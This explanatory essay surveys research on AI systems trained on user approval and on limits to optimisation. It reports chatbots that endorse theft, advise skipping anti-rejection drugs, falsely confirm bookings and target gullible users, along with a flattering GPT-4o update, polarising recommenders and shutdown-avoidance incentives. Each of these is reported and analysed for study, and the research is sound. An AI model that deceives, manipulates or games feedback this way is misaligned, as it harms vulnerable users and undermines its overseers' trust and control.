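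In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling her pharmacy's medicines to pay for more. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Williams and colleagues also print a conversation with a transplant patient who wondered whether to skip the drug that prevents organ rejection. The chatbot said that one missed dose probably wouldn't matter much, and the patient stopped taking the drug. When the tool for booking a table failed, the chatbot said that the table was booked. Training had similar effects on Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

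The therapy conversations show a system exploiting wants that people already have, since the pharmacist wanted to gamble and was asking for permission. The booking conversations show it creating a false belief, which gets a good rating until the user arrives at the restaurant. The action-advice conversations come closer to changing a want, because the chatbot sways someone who was undecided, but nobody measured whether the simulated patient still disliked the medicine afterwards. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction by calling what they found "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", an older term they think suits deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values.

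### Finding the users who can be swayed

Most people wouldn't give a thumbs-up to a therapist who recommends theft, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only a fraction of users would. The chatbot received notes about each user, as if from earlier conversations. The notes on susceptible users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the notes on everyone else described people who made their own decisions.

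Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the rest sensible advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of 98 users for every two it gained. A chatbot that can distinguish the two groups can gain approval from the susceptible users without losing it from the others, so training rewards exploiting even a tiny group.

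The chatbot learned to pick out susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the descriptions of character. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out from the rest of the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others, evidently because it had mistaken the users in that 20% for susceptible ones.

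Those percentages depend on a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, which classified each answer as harmful or not. It didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless the user was also labeled gullible. The researchers estimate that a chatbot could score at most about 85% in the versions without that label, so the 75% is only about 10 points below the maximum.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into every round, in some runs as much as 75% of the data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Having GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations before the chatbot learned from them often helped. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about reservations and learned to talk people out of making them, for instance by casting doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. GPT-4o-mini could see the tool's error messages and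 had been told that hiding them from the user was deceptive, but it still let many of the subtler answers through.

A developer would not have detected the problem with standard tests. Williams and colleagues ran their chatbots through two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the truth, and one of toxic language. The scores often hardly changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users. The chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same as the original model. Extra safety training improved the scores but left most of the harmful therapy behaviour in place, so a developer who relied on the scores would have been more confident in a chatbot that was nearly as harmful as before.

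Williams and colleagues also had a chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. In one case, the chatbot planned to validate a methamphetamine user's beliefs in order "to keep him coming back to therapy". This may not reflect a real motive, because the instructions made the chatbot repeatedly ask itself why it wanted what it wanted, and a model prompted this way may well invent reasons. The researchers compare the chatbot's justifications to motivated reasoning in people, and they don't claim to know what produced its answers.

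The simulated users existed only during the conversation, so they couldn't relapse, talk it over with family, or regret their ratings a week later. In most of the settings, the same Llama model played both the chatbot and the user, so the chatbot may partly have learned what appeals to a copy of itself. We can't infer from the study how many real people would reward such behaviour, and Williams and colleagues don't say that we can. Their argument depends only on a small minority doing so, which is easy to believe. They expected a trial with real users to be very costly and perhaps unethical, because it might involve urging addicts to relapse. Instead, they point to a study by Wen and colleagues, which used real evaluators and lower stakes and found that training on human feedback can make a model better at passing off wrong answers as right.

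The study also doesn't show what effect long-term planning has. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much. In the cookie example, by contrast, a longer planning horizon gives the system a much stronger incentive to use hypnosis.

### Recommenders that move people's tastes

Researchers have studied changes in preference more directly with recommender systems, though mostly in simulations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented each simulated user's preference as a direction, measured in degrees. Users got more out of items closer to that direction. All users started with preferences near 130 degrees. At each step, a user chose an item from a list, and her preference then drifted towards preferences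 she expected the recommender to serve well. The researchers took this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. They also made users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees more predictable, so a recommender could satisfy them more reliably.

One experiment compared a short-sighted recommender, which sought engagement only at the current step, with one that used reinforcement learning to plan for engagement over the whole run. The planning recommender moved users' tastes far from where they had started and made them similar to one another. The short-sighted recommender moved tastes the same way, but much less, so a system can change what people like even when it doesn't plan ahead.

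To judge the results, Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommender had shown them items at random. They also trained a planner whose reward was the sum of all three scores.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Planner | Planner rewarded for all three |
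|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

By its users' current tastes, the ordinary planner was the best of these recommenders. By their original tastes, what it gave them was slightly worse than nothing. The combined reward largely cured this, at a cost that Carroll and colleagues call slight. But engagement fell by about 30% compared with the ordinary planner, and a company would surely notice that. (It was only about 8% below the short-sighted recommender, so a company that had never used a planner would lose much less.)

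A real company can't observe preferences, so the researchers also tested whether it could estimate them. They trained a model on the choices of simulated users and had it predict how each recommender would change their preferences. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated how well the ordinary planner would score by users' starting preferences, predicting 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. A designer who rejected only recommenders with negative estimated scores would have accepted this one.

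Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a simpler simulation for *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one after another, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Articles from the opposing side make him more partisan, which gradually raises his chance of clicking on left-wing articles, up to 75%.

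If the recommender showed him only left-wing articles, it would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose that eight right-wing articles were enough to bring him to the limit. Showing those first would get about 0.8 clicks, and the remaining 22 left-wing articles would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. The number eight is invented, but making him angrier gets more clicks as long as it takes sixteen right-wing articles or fewer.

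The recommender found this strategy through Q-learning, a standard method for learning by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the articles to identify the type of user. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, although they earned few clicks, and later earned its reward from left-wing ones. It exploited polarisation with four of its five simulated users, all but the centrist.

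Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, citing research in which exposure to opposing views on social media hardened people's own. Carroll and colleagues likewise say that they chose conditions in which a planner would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Both simulations show that ordinary learning algorithms will find and use such an effect if it exists, even when nobody tells them to look for it. Neither shows how easily real people's tastes change.

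Experiments on real platforms have produced less dramatic results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed around the 2020 US election. Over three months, those users spent much less time on the platforms but showed no significant change in political polarisation or knowledge. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues reduced some users' exposure to content from like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

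A more drastic change, taking the system away, did have some effect. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants' political views became somewhat less polarised, and they knew less about the news. They also still used Facebook less after the payments ended, which is about as close as this research comes to showing a lasting change in what people want.

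These results are evidence against the idea that an ordinary feed quickly reshapes its users' politics, but they are weaker evidence against the cookie argument. Political views may be unusually hard to change because people hear about politics from many other sources, and a taste for a kind of video or snack may change more easily. Three months is also short compared with the years many people had already spent on Facebook. And an average over thousands of users could hide a large effect on a few, like the harm Williams and colleagues' chatbot did to a small number of its users.

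### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users after the company added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its training, which shows that training on approval can lead to flattery outside a simulation. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the release process included no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

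OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

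In this case the system exploited a want that people already had. Many of us like to hear that we are right, and this affects what we click. OpenAI published no evidence that the update changed anybody's preferences. It was reversed quickly, which might suggest that users kept their old standards and objected when the model fell short of them. Anyone who had come to prefer the flattery would have had no reason to complain, so we can't use complaints to count them.

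The episode also resembles the therapy experiment in a smaller way, since ChatGPT can remember facts about its users, much as the therapy chatbot had notes on its patients. OpenAI says this memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but it found no evidence that memory makes the model more flattering in general.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them. These measures give more weight to people's considered judgement and less to their clicks. They should catch a model that flatters everybody, since any tester can notice it, but they could miss one that flatters only 2% of users.

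In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people to test how flattery affects those who receive it. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

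Flattery changed what participants believed and intended to do, and it also raised the ratings. A company that trained a system on those ratings would get more flattery. The experiments did not establish a lasting change in preference, although such a change might begin with a greater willingness to return to the flattering system.

### Persuading real people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how far an AI system can persuade people when instructed to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They released the results in June 2026 and have since added a follow-up survey.

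In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and nobody told them which. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

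The human persuaders were skilled and had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The best amateurs were selected through a tournament of 1,154 people, and the professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

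| Human persuaders | Conversations | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best amateurs | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points. Among people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

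Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. These debaters made about 50% more factual claims than before, but they improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI stayed ahead by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed.

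This suggests that the AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had made things up.

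The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with the control group, an AI model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. The researchers had registered their plans for the main experiments in advance, but not the plan for this follow-up, so the 1.9-point result should be treated with a little more caution.

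The follow-up matters more to the question of hypnosis than the victory over the debaters, because it shows that 15 minutes with an AI can still have a small effect on real people many months later. But agreement with a policy depends partly on what a person believes the policy would do, so a lasting change in agreement may not be a change in what the person wants.

Fading effects would discourage a cookie assistant scored on the share of wants it satisfies, because it gains from hypnosis only if the change lasts. An assistant scored on the number of wants it satisfies would still have a reason to hypnotize its owner, because it gains on the first day. An assistant that lives with its owner can also repeat itself every afternoon. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations with an AI sustain or strengthen an effect.

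These experiments measured how well AI models could persuade people when instructed to. They did not test whether a system trained to satisfy people would start trying to persuade them without being told to.

### When influence counts as manipulation

A friend who explains the case against a policy and a swindler both change people's minds, so researchers who want to call only the swindler a manipulator need a criterion. The same system counts as manipulative under some of the criteria they have proposed but not under others.

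To test whether a system exploits its influence over its users, Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine the same training in a world where recommendations can't affect what users later prefer. If the resulting system would act differently in at least one situation, the real one is exploiting its influence. This test is close to the one Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents, and it doesn't require examining the system's internal workings. The recommender that showed right-wing articles to left-wing users clearly meets it, since those articles earned few clicks on their own.

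The flattering GPT-4o probably doesn't meet this criterion. Users clicked the thumbs-up because they enjoyed the answer, so OpenAI would have got much the same model even if flattery had no effect on anyone's preferences. The same is true of most of Williams and colleagues' therapy conversations, which ended after a single answer. Both systems harmed people, or could have, by exploiting preferences that users already had. On the other hand, an app that taught someone to love opera by starting with the famous tunes would meet the criterion, and few people would call that manipulation.

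Carroll and colleagues measure how far a user's preferences have moved from a baseline they consider reasonably safe, such as the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations. A large distance is a reason to investigate the system but doesn't prove that it is harmful. They admit that the list of safe changes will always be incomplete, so the measure will flag some harmless systems. Random recommendations are also an odd substitute for having no recommender, since people who choose for themselves don't choose at random.

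The definition of hypnosis used here depends instead on whether the influence goes through the person's own judgement. The false booking confirmations bypassed the judgement of the user, who had no way to see the error. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations are harder to classify, and neither hypnosis nor ordinary discussion describes them well. The AI gave people reasons, which they were free to reject, and many did. But someone who gives way to 37 claims in 14 minutes, without being able to tell which are true, has not exercised much judgement.

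On any of these criteria, the experiments have not shown a real case like the cookie assistant. Nobody has yet shown that a system trained only to satisfy real people's wants learned to change those wants, and that the change outlasted the system. Recommenders in simulations have learned to change what users want, but those users were simulated and designed to be changeable. The most durable effect of an AI on real people in these experiments was about two points out of a hundred, and that system had been instructed to persuade. Hypnosis in the everyday sense therefore looks unlikely for now. A slow drift in taste over years of daily use remains quite possible, and none of these studies lasted long enough to rule it out.

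A company could use a harmless subject, such as cooking videos, to test whether its recommender changes users' tastes. It would randomly assign users to two versions of the system, one rewarded for the clicks it actually gets and the other for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original tastes. After a year, the company would show everyone the same varied selection for a month and record what they chose. If the two groups still chose differently at the end of that month, the difference in reward would have changed what people like.

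## Why "as much as possible" makes the problem worse

If the owner tells her household assistant to bring her two cookies, it is finished for the day once she has them. If she instead tells it to satisfy as many of her wants as possible, it still brings two cookies but then keeps going, because each further want it satisfies adds a point to its score and baking a cookie subtracts only 0.1.

With an open-ended goal, a higher score is always better. The assistant earns the easy points first, by baking well and having the cookies ready when she comes home. After that, only unusual plans can add much, because it is already doing the ordinary things. Her appetite limits the score to two, so a plan that removes this limit would raise the score more than any improvement in the baking.

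*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on self-improving coding agents, compares a bounded score to an exam marked out of 100. A student who has 95 can gain at most five more marks, however long she revises. The paper describes scores with no maximum, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second, as highly open to exploitation, though it offers no proof. A maximum doesn't prevent cheating, but it limits how much cheating can raise the score.

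### Diminishing returns

Designers might try to limit an open-ended score by making each cookie count for less than the one before. Suppose the score for *c* cookies is ln(1 + *c*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The first cookie adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the twentieth only 0.05. If each cookie takes effort worth *k* points, the assistant maximises ln(1 + *c*) − *kc*. One more cookie is worth baking roughly as long as 1/(1 + *c*) is greater than *k*, so the best number is 1/*k* − 1.

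| Effort per cookie (*k*) | Best number of cookies |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 999 |

The score makes two cookies the right answer only if baking is very laborious. A more capable assistant bakes with less effort, so it overshoots further even with the same score. On the earlier benefit curve, the owner's benefit is already −45 at nine cookies.

The assistant also still gains from hypnotising its owner. Suppose *k* is 0.1, only cookies she wants count, and hypnotising her takes effort worth 3 points. Serving two cookies nets 0.90 points a day, and serving nine once she wants nine nets 1.40. The extra 0.50 a day offsets the effort on the sixth day. When every want counted equally, the assistant gained more than that effort on the first day, so diminishing returns delay the benefit by less than a week.

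The assistant overshoots less when the score has an upper limit. For example, the score 1 − e^(−*c*) approaches 1 but never reaches it. With that score, the assistant bakes 2 cookies when *k* is 0.1 and 7 when *k* is 0.001, compared with 9 and 999 for the logarithm. If the score stops rising at 2 cookies, the assistant bakes 2 however little effort they take.

### The cauldron

A planner can keep working endlessly toward a goal even when the score has a maximum, because it is never quite certain that it has reached the maximum. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) explains this with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose Mickey programs the broom to choose the action with the highest expected score, where the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Filling a second cauldron wouldn't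 raise the score. But if the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and still has pails of water available, it keeps pouring, because there might be a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

Suppose the kitchen assistant scores 1 if its owner has two cookies by evening and 0 otherwise. Its usual plan works with probability 0.99. Baking a spare batch would raise this to 0.999, adding 0.009 to the expected score, so a maximiser bakes the spare batch unless the penalty for the extra effort is more than 0.009. The next step, from 0.999 to 0.9999, adds only 0.0009. If the effort penalty is 0.001 per step, the assistant stops at 0.999. If the penalty for a more capable assistant is only a millionth of a point per step, it goes on to 0.999999.

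The assistant can harmlessly raise its probability of success by baking a spare batch of cookies. But once it has plenty of flour and a second oven, most of the remaining ways to fail involve people. The owner might go out to dinner, decide she would prefer fruit, or switch the assistant off. To raise the probability any further, the assistant has to influence what she wants or does.

Soares argues that the broom has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because being shut down would leave the cauldron less likely to be full. Mickey could change the score so that the broom also earns points for stopping when he presses a button. If stopping earns less than filling the cauldron, the broom has a reason to keep him away from the button. If stopping earns more, the broom has a reason to get him to press the button. If the two earn exactly the same, pressing the button no longer affects the broom's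 score, so the broom has no reason to keep the button working and would accept an update that deleted it.

Some of this trouble comes from what the score omits. Mickey also wants to avoid flooding the workshop, and if the score penalised flooding, the extra pails would lower the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem showed how much can depend on such omissions. But the endless pouring comes from maximising an expectation, which most machines don't do. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating off when its thermometer reads 20 degrees, without accounting for the chance that the reading is slightly wrong.

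### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for aiming at a good enough outcome instead of the best possible one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a foraging animal, which needs enough energy to survive the night, not the most it could obtain. In the paper's model, an agent values each action by multiplying the share of past trials in which it took that action by how far the action's results lie above or below a satisfaction level.

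Suppose the level is two cookies eaten a day, and the assistant has baked ginger cookies on 80% of days and oat cookies on 20%. If the owner eats 1.5 of either kind on average, ginger is worth 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4 and oat −0.1, so the assistant tries oat again. As long as no option reaches the level, the rule favours whatever the assistant has tried least. If instead she eats 2.2 of the ginger and 2.5 of the oat, ginger is worth 0.16 and oat 0.10, so the assistant stays with ginger even though it has recorded a higher average for oat.

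That is a more modest aim, but a satisfaction level excludes fewer plans than it seems to. Hypnotising the owner into eating twenty cookies meets a level of two just as well as baking two does, so an assistant might settle on whichever acceptable plan it finds first. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduces work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, mentions the related objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do the job, since maximising is an extremely effective way to get a good enough result.

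*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models. Its method steers a model while it writes an answer, without retraining it. The method maximises one main objective and requires the others only to reach acceptable thresholds. With GPT-4 as the judge, it had a higher win-or-tie rate than older methods. But GPT-4's judgment is itself a proxy, and the method still maximises the main objective without a limit.

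### Choosing at random among good plans

Taylor proposed the quantiliser, a different way to limit how hard a system optimises. Its designers first need a base distribution, which gives every plan a probability, such as how likely a person would be to carry it out. The quantiliser ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws one of them at random, with the same relative odds as in the base distribution.

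Suppose that 1 in 1,000 ordinary plans uses hypnosis, and that this plan scores best. A maximiser picks it every time. A quantiliser that chooses at random from the top 10% has 100 plans left, so it picks hypnosis 1% of the time. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple will almost certainly be good, even if the person taking it can't recognise a rotten one.

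The general rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let γ(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* in the base distribution, and let *h*(*a*) be the harm it does that the score leaves out, which is never less than zero. The quantiliser discards most of the plans. To make the remaining probabilities add up to 1, it divides them by *q*, so its probability *p*(*a*) of choosing any plan is at most γ(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all plans gives

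Σ *p*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *h*(*a*).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from picking an ordinary plan at random, which means at most ten times for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%. This limit is useful because the designers only have to be confident that ordinary plans do little harm on average. They don't have to know which plans are harmful, or why.

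Lowering *q* raises both the score and the risk. Suppose the scores of ordinary plans are spread evenly from 0 to 10, hypnosis does 100 points of harm, and no other plan does any.

| The assistant picks from | Average score | Chance of hypnosis | Expected harm | Score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 5 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| The top 50% | 7.5 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| The top 10% | 9.5 | 1% | 1 | 8.5 |
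| The top 1% | 9.95 | 10% | 10 | −0.05 |
| The best plan only | 10 | 100% | 100 | −90 |

Choosing from the top 10% gets most of the possible score at a small risk. Choosing from the top 1% instead adds 0.45 to the score and 9 to the harm. But the designers see only the scores, which keep improving down the table. *Embedded Agency* describes *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The best setting here is about 14%, but the designers could calculate it only if they already knew how much harm ordinary plans do.

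Taylor also proved that if designers limit how much more likely than usual the system may make any plan, no rule within that limit gets a higher expected score than quantilising. The essay *when to use quantilization* uses this result to explain why designers can't get the same protection by deducting points for unusual plans. A system that maximises its score minus such a deduction still tends to settle on one plan, and if that plan has a hidden harm, nothing limits the harm.

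The guarantee holds only if hidden effects can be very bad but not very good. If ordinary plans are safe on average only because some do a great deal of unnoticed good, the quantiliser may discard those plans. The essay concludes that when hidden effects can be enormous in either direction, only imitation (setting *q* to 100%) guarantees anything. It considers this assumption right for a fully general, autonomous task, so the case for quantilisers is stronger for small jobs than for ambitious ones.

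*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward readings are wrong in a few places. For example, a robot might be in a building with 10,000 rooms, where the true rewards range evenly from 0 to 1. In one room, a faulty sensor always reads 1 although the true reward is 0. A maximiser could move into that room and stay there. The quantilising agent visits every room, then moves into one chosen at random from those with readings above a threshold. The best threshold is 1 minus the square root of the share of faulty rooms. Here that is 0.99, which gives an expected true reward of at least 0.98. If 1 room in 100 is faulty, the threshold falls to 0.9 and the minimum expected reward to 0.81.

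### Where quantilisers fall short

The bound is only as good as the base distribution, and people's ordinary behaviour isn't always safe. Hosts, for example, often coax guests to eat more than they want. If 5% of people's plans for feeding a guest involve such coaxing, and these plans score well, they can make up half of the top 10%.

An assistant also makes repeated choices. If it has a 1% chance of choosing hypnosis each day, it has about a 97% chance of doing so at least once in a year, and the owner's new appetite may last. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have extremely high or low expected scores.

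A quantiliser's limit on rare bad plans also applies to rare good ones. If one baker in a million would think of a certain excellent recipe, a quantiliser choosing from the top 1% will use it at most once in 10,000 tries. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants an AI system to find a cure that no human researcher would have thought of. MIRI says that such systems would reduce both the benefits and the risks of AI that is smarter than people.

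Quantilisers may avoid building a maximiser, but this too depends on the base distribution. MIRI points out that a quantiliser will rarely hand its work to a maximiser if people would consider that bizarre. *Embedded Agency* gives less reason for hope, since a quantiliser has no special reason to make the systems it builds quantilisers too. People now hand a great deal of work to AI systems, so delegation is no longer bizarre, and a base distribution drawn from today's behaviour would include a lot of it.

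*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) casts doubt on the idea that only maximisers are dangerous. It argues that many ways of making decisions tend to lead to power-seeking, which keeps more options open. Its analysis includes quantilisers, but the version it analyses draws from all available outcomes with equal probability. A quantiliser based on human behaviour should seldom try to take over a bakery to get two cookies, because most people never try to.

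Marklund and colleagues also studied what happens if designers limit how hard an agent optimises. The agent weighs its proxy score against how far its choices move from an uninformed agent's, measured by KL divergence. They proved that however little the designers say about their preferences, some proxy and some degree of optimisation do better than the uninformed agent, provided that some of the uninformed agent's best policies turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early.

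The theorem shows that a good setting exists, but not how to find it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, because training never makes a model satisfy its objective exactly and the objective never captures everything the developers intended. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. If developers cannot locate the breaking point, they would have to set the limit well short of where they expect trouble, and could only guess how far short.

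### Making change expensive

Soares's talk also lists impact measures among the open research problems. An impact penalty deducts points for changing the world, including in ways the designers didn't anticipate. In the kitchen, it might deduct one point for each cookie by which the owner's appetite changes. If the penalty applies only once, the assistant loses 18 points for raising her appetite from two to twenty, and recovers them by the second day. If it applies every day the change lasts, hypnosis is never worthwhile, because the daily deduction of 18 cancels everything the assistant nets from serving her twenty.

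However, a daily deduction also penalizes the assistant for changes it didn't cause. If the owner takes up running and gets hungrier, the assistant loses points, so it has a reason to discourage her from running. The designers could deduct points only for changes the assistant caused, but that takes the same guesswork as the counterfactual method.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a way to make the agent itself wary of anything new. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers have the agent believe that a reward of −*L* is also possible, for some large *L*. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel scheme and a lot to lose. Suppose it earns 0.9 a day and *L* is 1,000. A new scheme could add at most 0.1 to one day's reward, so for a single day it is not worth trying if the agent believes the chance of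 getting −1,000 is above about 1 in 10,000.

This approach works only because the reward has a ceiling. With an open-ended reward, some scheme might always offer enough reward to justify its risk. Ebtekar and Cohen add mentors, safe decision-makers who take over whenever the agent expects its rewards to fall below a fixed threshold. They proved that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor. They also proved, roughly, that the agent's own optimising never causes an event with a simple enough description before a mentor has caused it. For example, if no mentor has ever hypnotised anyone, the agent won't be the first, as long as "hypnotised" has a simple enough description. These results are mathematical. In practice, the hardest part may be finding mentors who are safe and good at the job.

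### Giving the system what it wants

The proposals so far try to keep a system from pursuing a goal too far. In 2026, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggested that developers should sometimes satisfy the goal instead. Suppose training accidentally gives an AI system a preference for high scores from its grader. Developers can easily satisfy this preference, and refusing gives the system a reason to cheat. Redwood Research compares such preferences to hunger. A good person can be hungry, and almost anyone would steal if it were the only way to eat, but people with enough to eat rarely need to.

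The procedure starts with developers offering the system real choices between a guaranteed benefit, such as a high reward, and a 99% chance of whatever it wants most among the things they can easily provide. They adjust the guaranteed benefit until the system is roughly indifferent between the two. They then provide that benefit on every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, unless they catch the system undermining their control. If the system has no other unintended wants, it should try to seize control only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep providing the benefit. If it is 90% confident of that, it needs a chance above about 89%.

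This deal works only if the system's want has a limit. An assistant that wants its owner to have two cookies can get nearly everything it wants from its developers. They can never give enough to one that wants to satisfy as many wants as possible. Redwood Research therefore excludes ambitious goals from the deal, and warns that the deal could make them worse. If 90% of a system's unintended motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a wish for power, removing the first part leaves the wish for power as the main unintended motive, although the system would still stand to lose what its developers give it. Redwood Research also doesn't expect the deal to hold once AI systems are vastly more powerful than people.

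The system may also put in less effort. A model that keeps trying after its program has failed ten tests may be doing so to get the reward, and might stop early if it already has it. Some people who commented on drafts couldn't see why usefulness would suffer, while others thought this problem was almost certain to make the proposal fail. Redwood Research thinks a little extra training might solve the problem, but the training could also make the system harder to satisfy.

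There is hardly any evidence so far on whether the procedure works. When the proposal's author tried it on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of this kind. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, which the author made. A system without such preferences would answer this way, but so would one that thought it shouldn't have them.

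### Do systems respect a limit they understand?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could manage quantities that shouldn't grow without limit. In the simplest task, a model had to keep a level near a target by choosing how much to consume at each step. The level also changed at random, falling by one unit per step on average, so consuming about one unit per step was enough to keep it near the target. Each unit consumed earned a point, but once the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. At 11 units over the target, it would lose 110 points per step.

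Another task had diminishing returns. At each step, the model divided up to ten units between two stocks. It earned a logarithmic reward for each stock and lost points if it let one get far ahead of the other. In every task, the text showed the model each reward separately, and the behaviour the researchers wanted also scored best. Each model played each task ten times, for 100 steps each time.

The models did well throughout some runs, but in many others they behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted. For instance, they consumed more and more after passing the target, or built up one stock and neglected the other. They seemed to understand the instructions, and their context windows had plenty of room left for the game's history.

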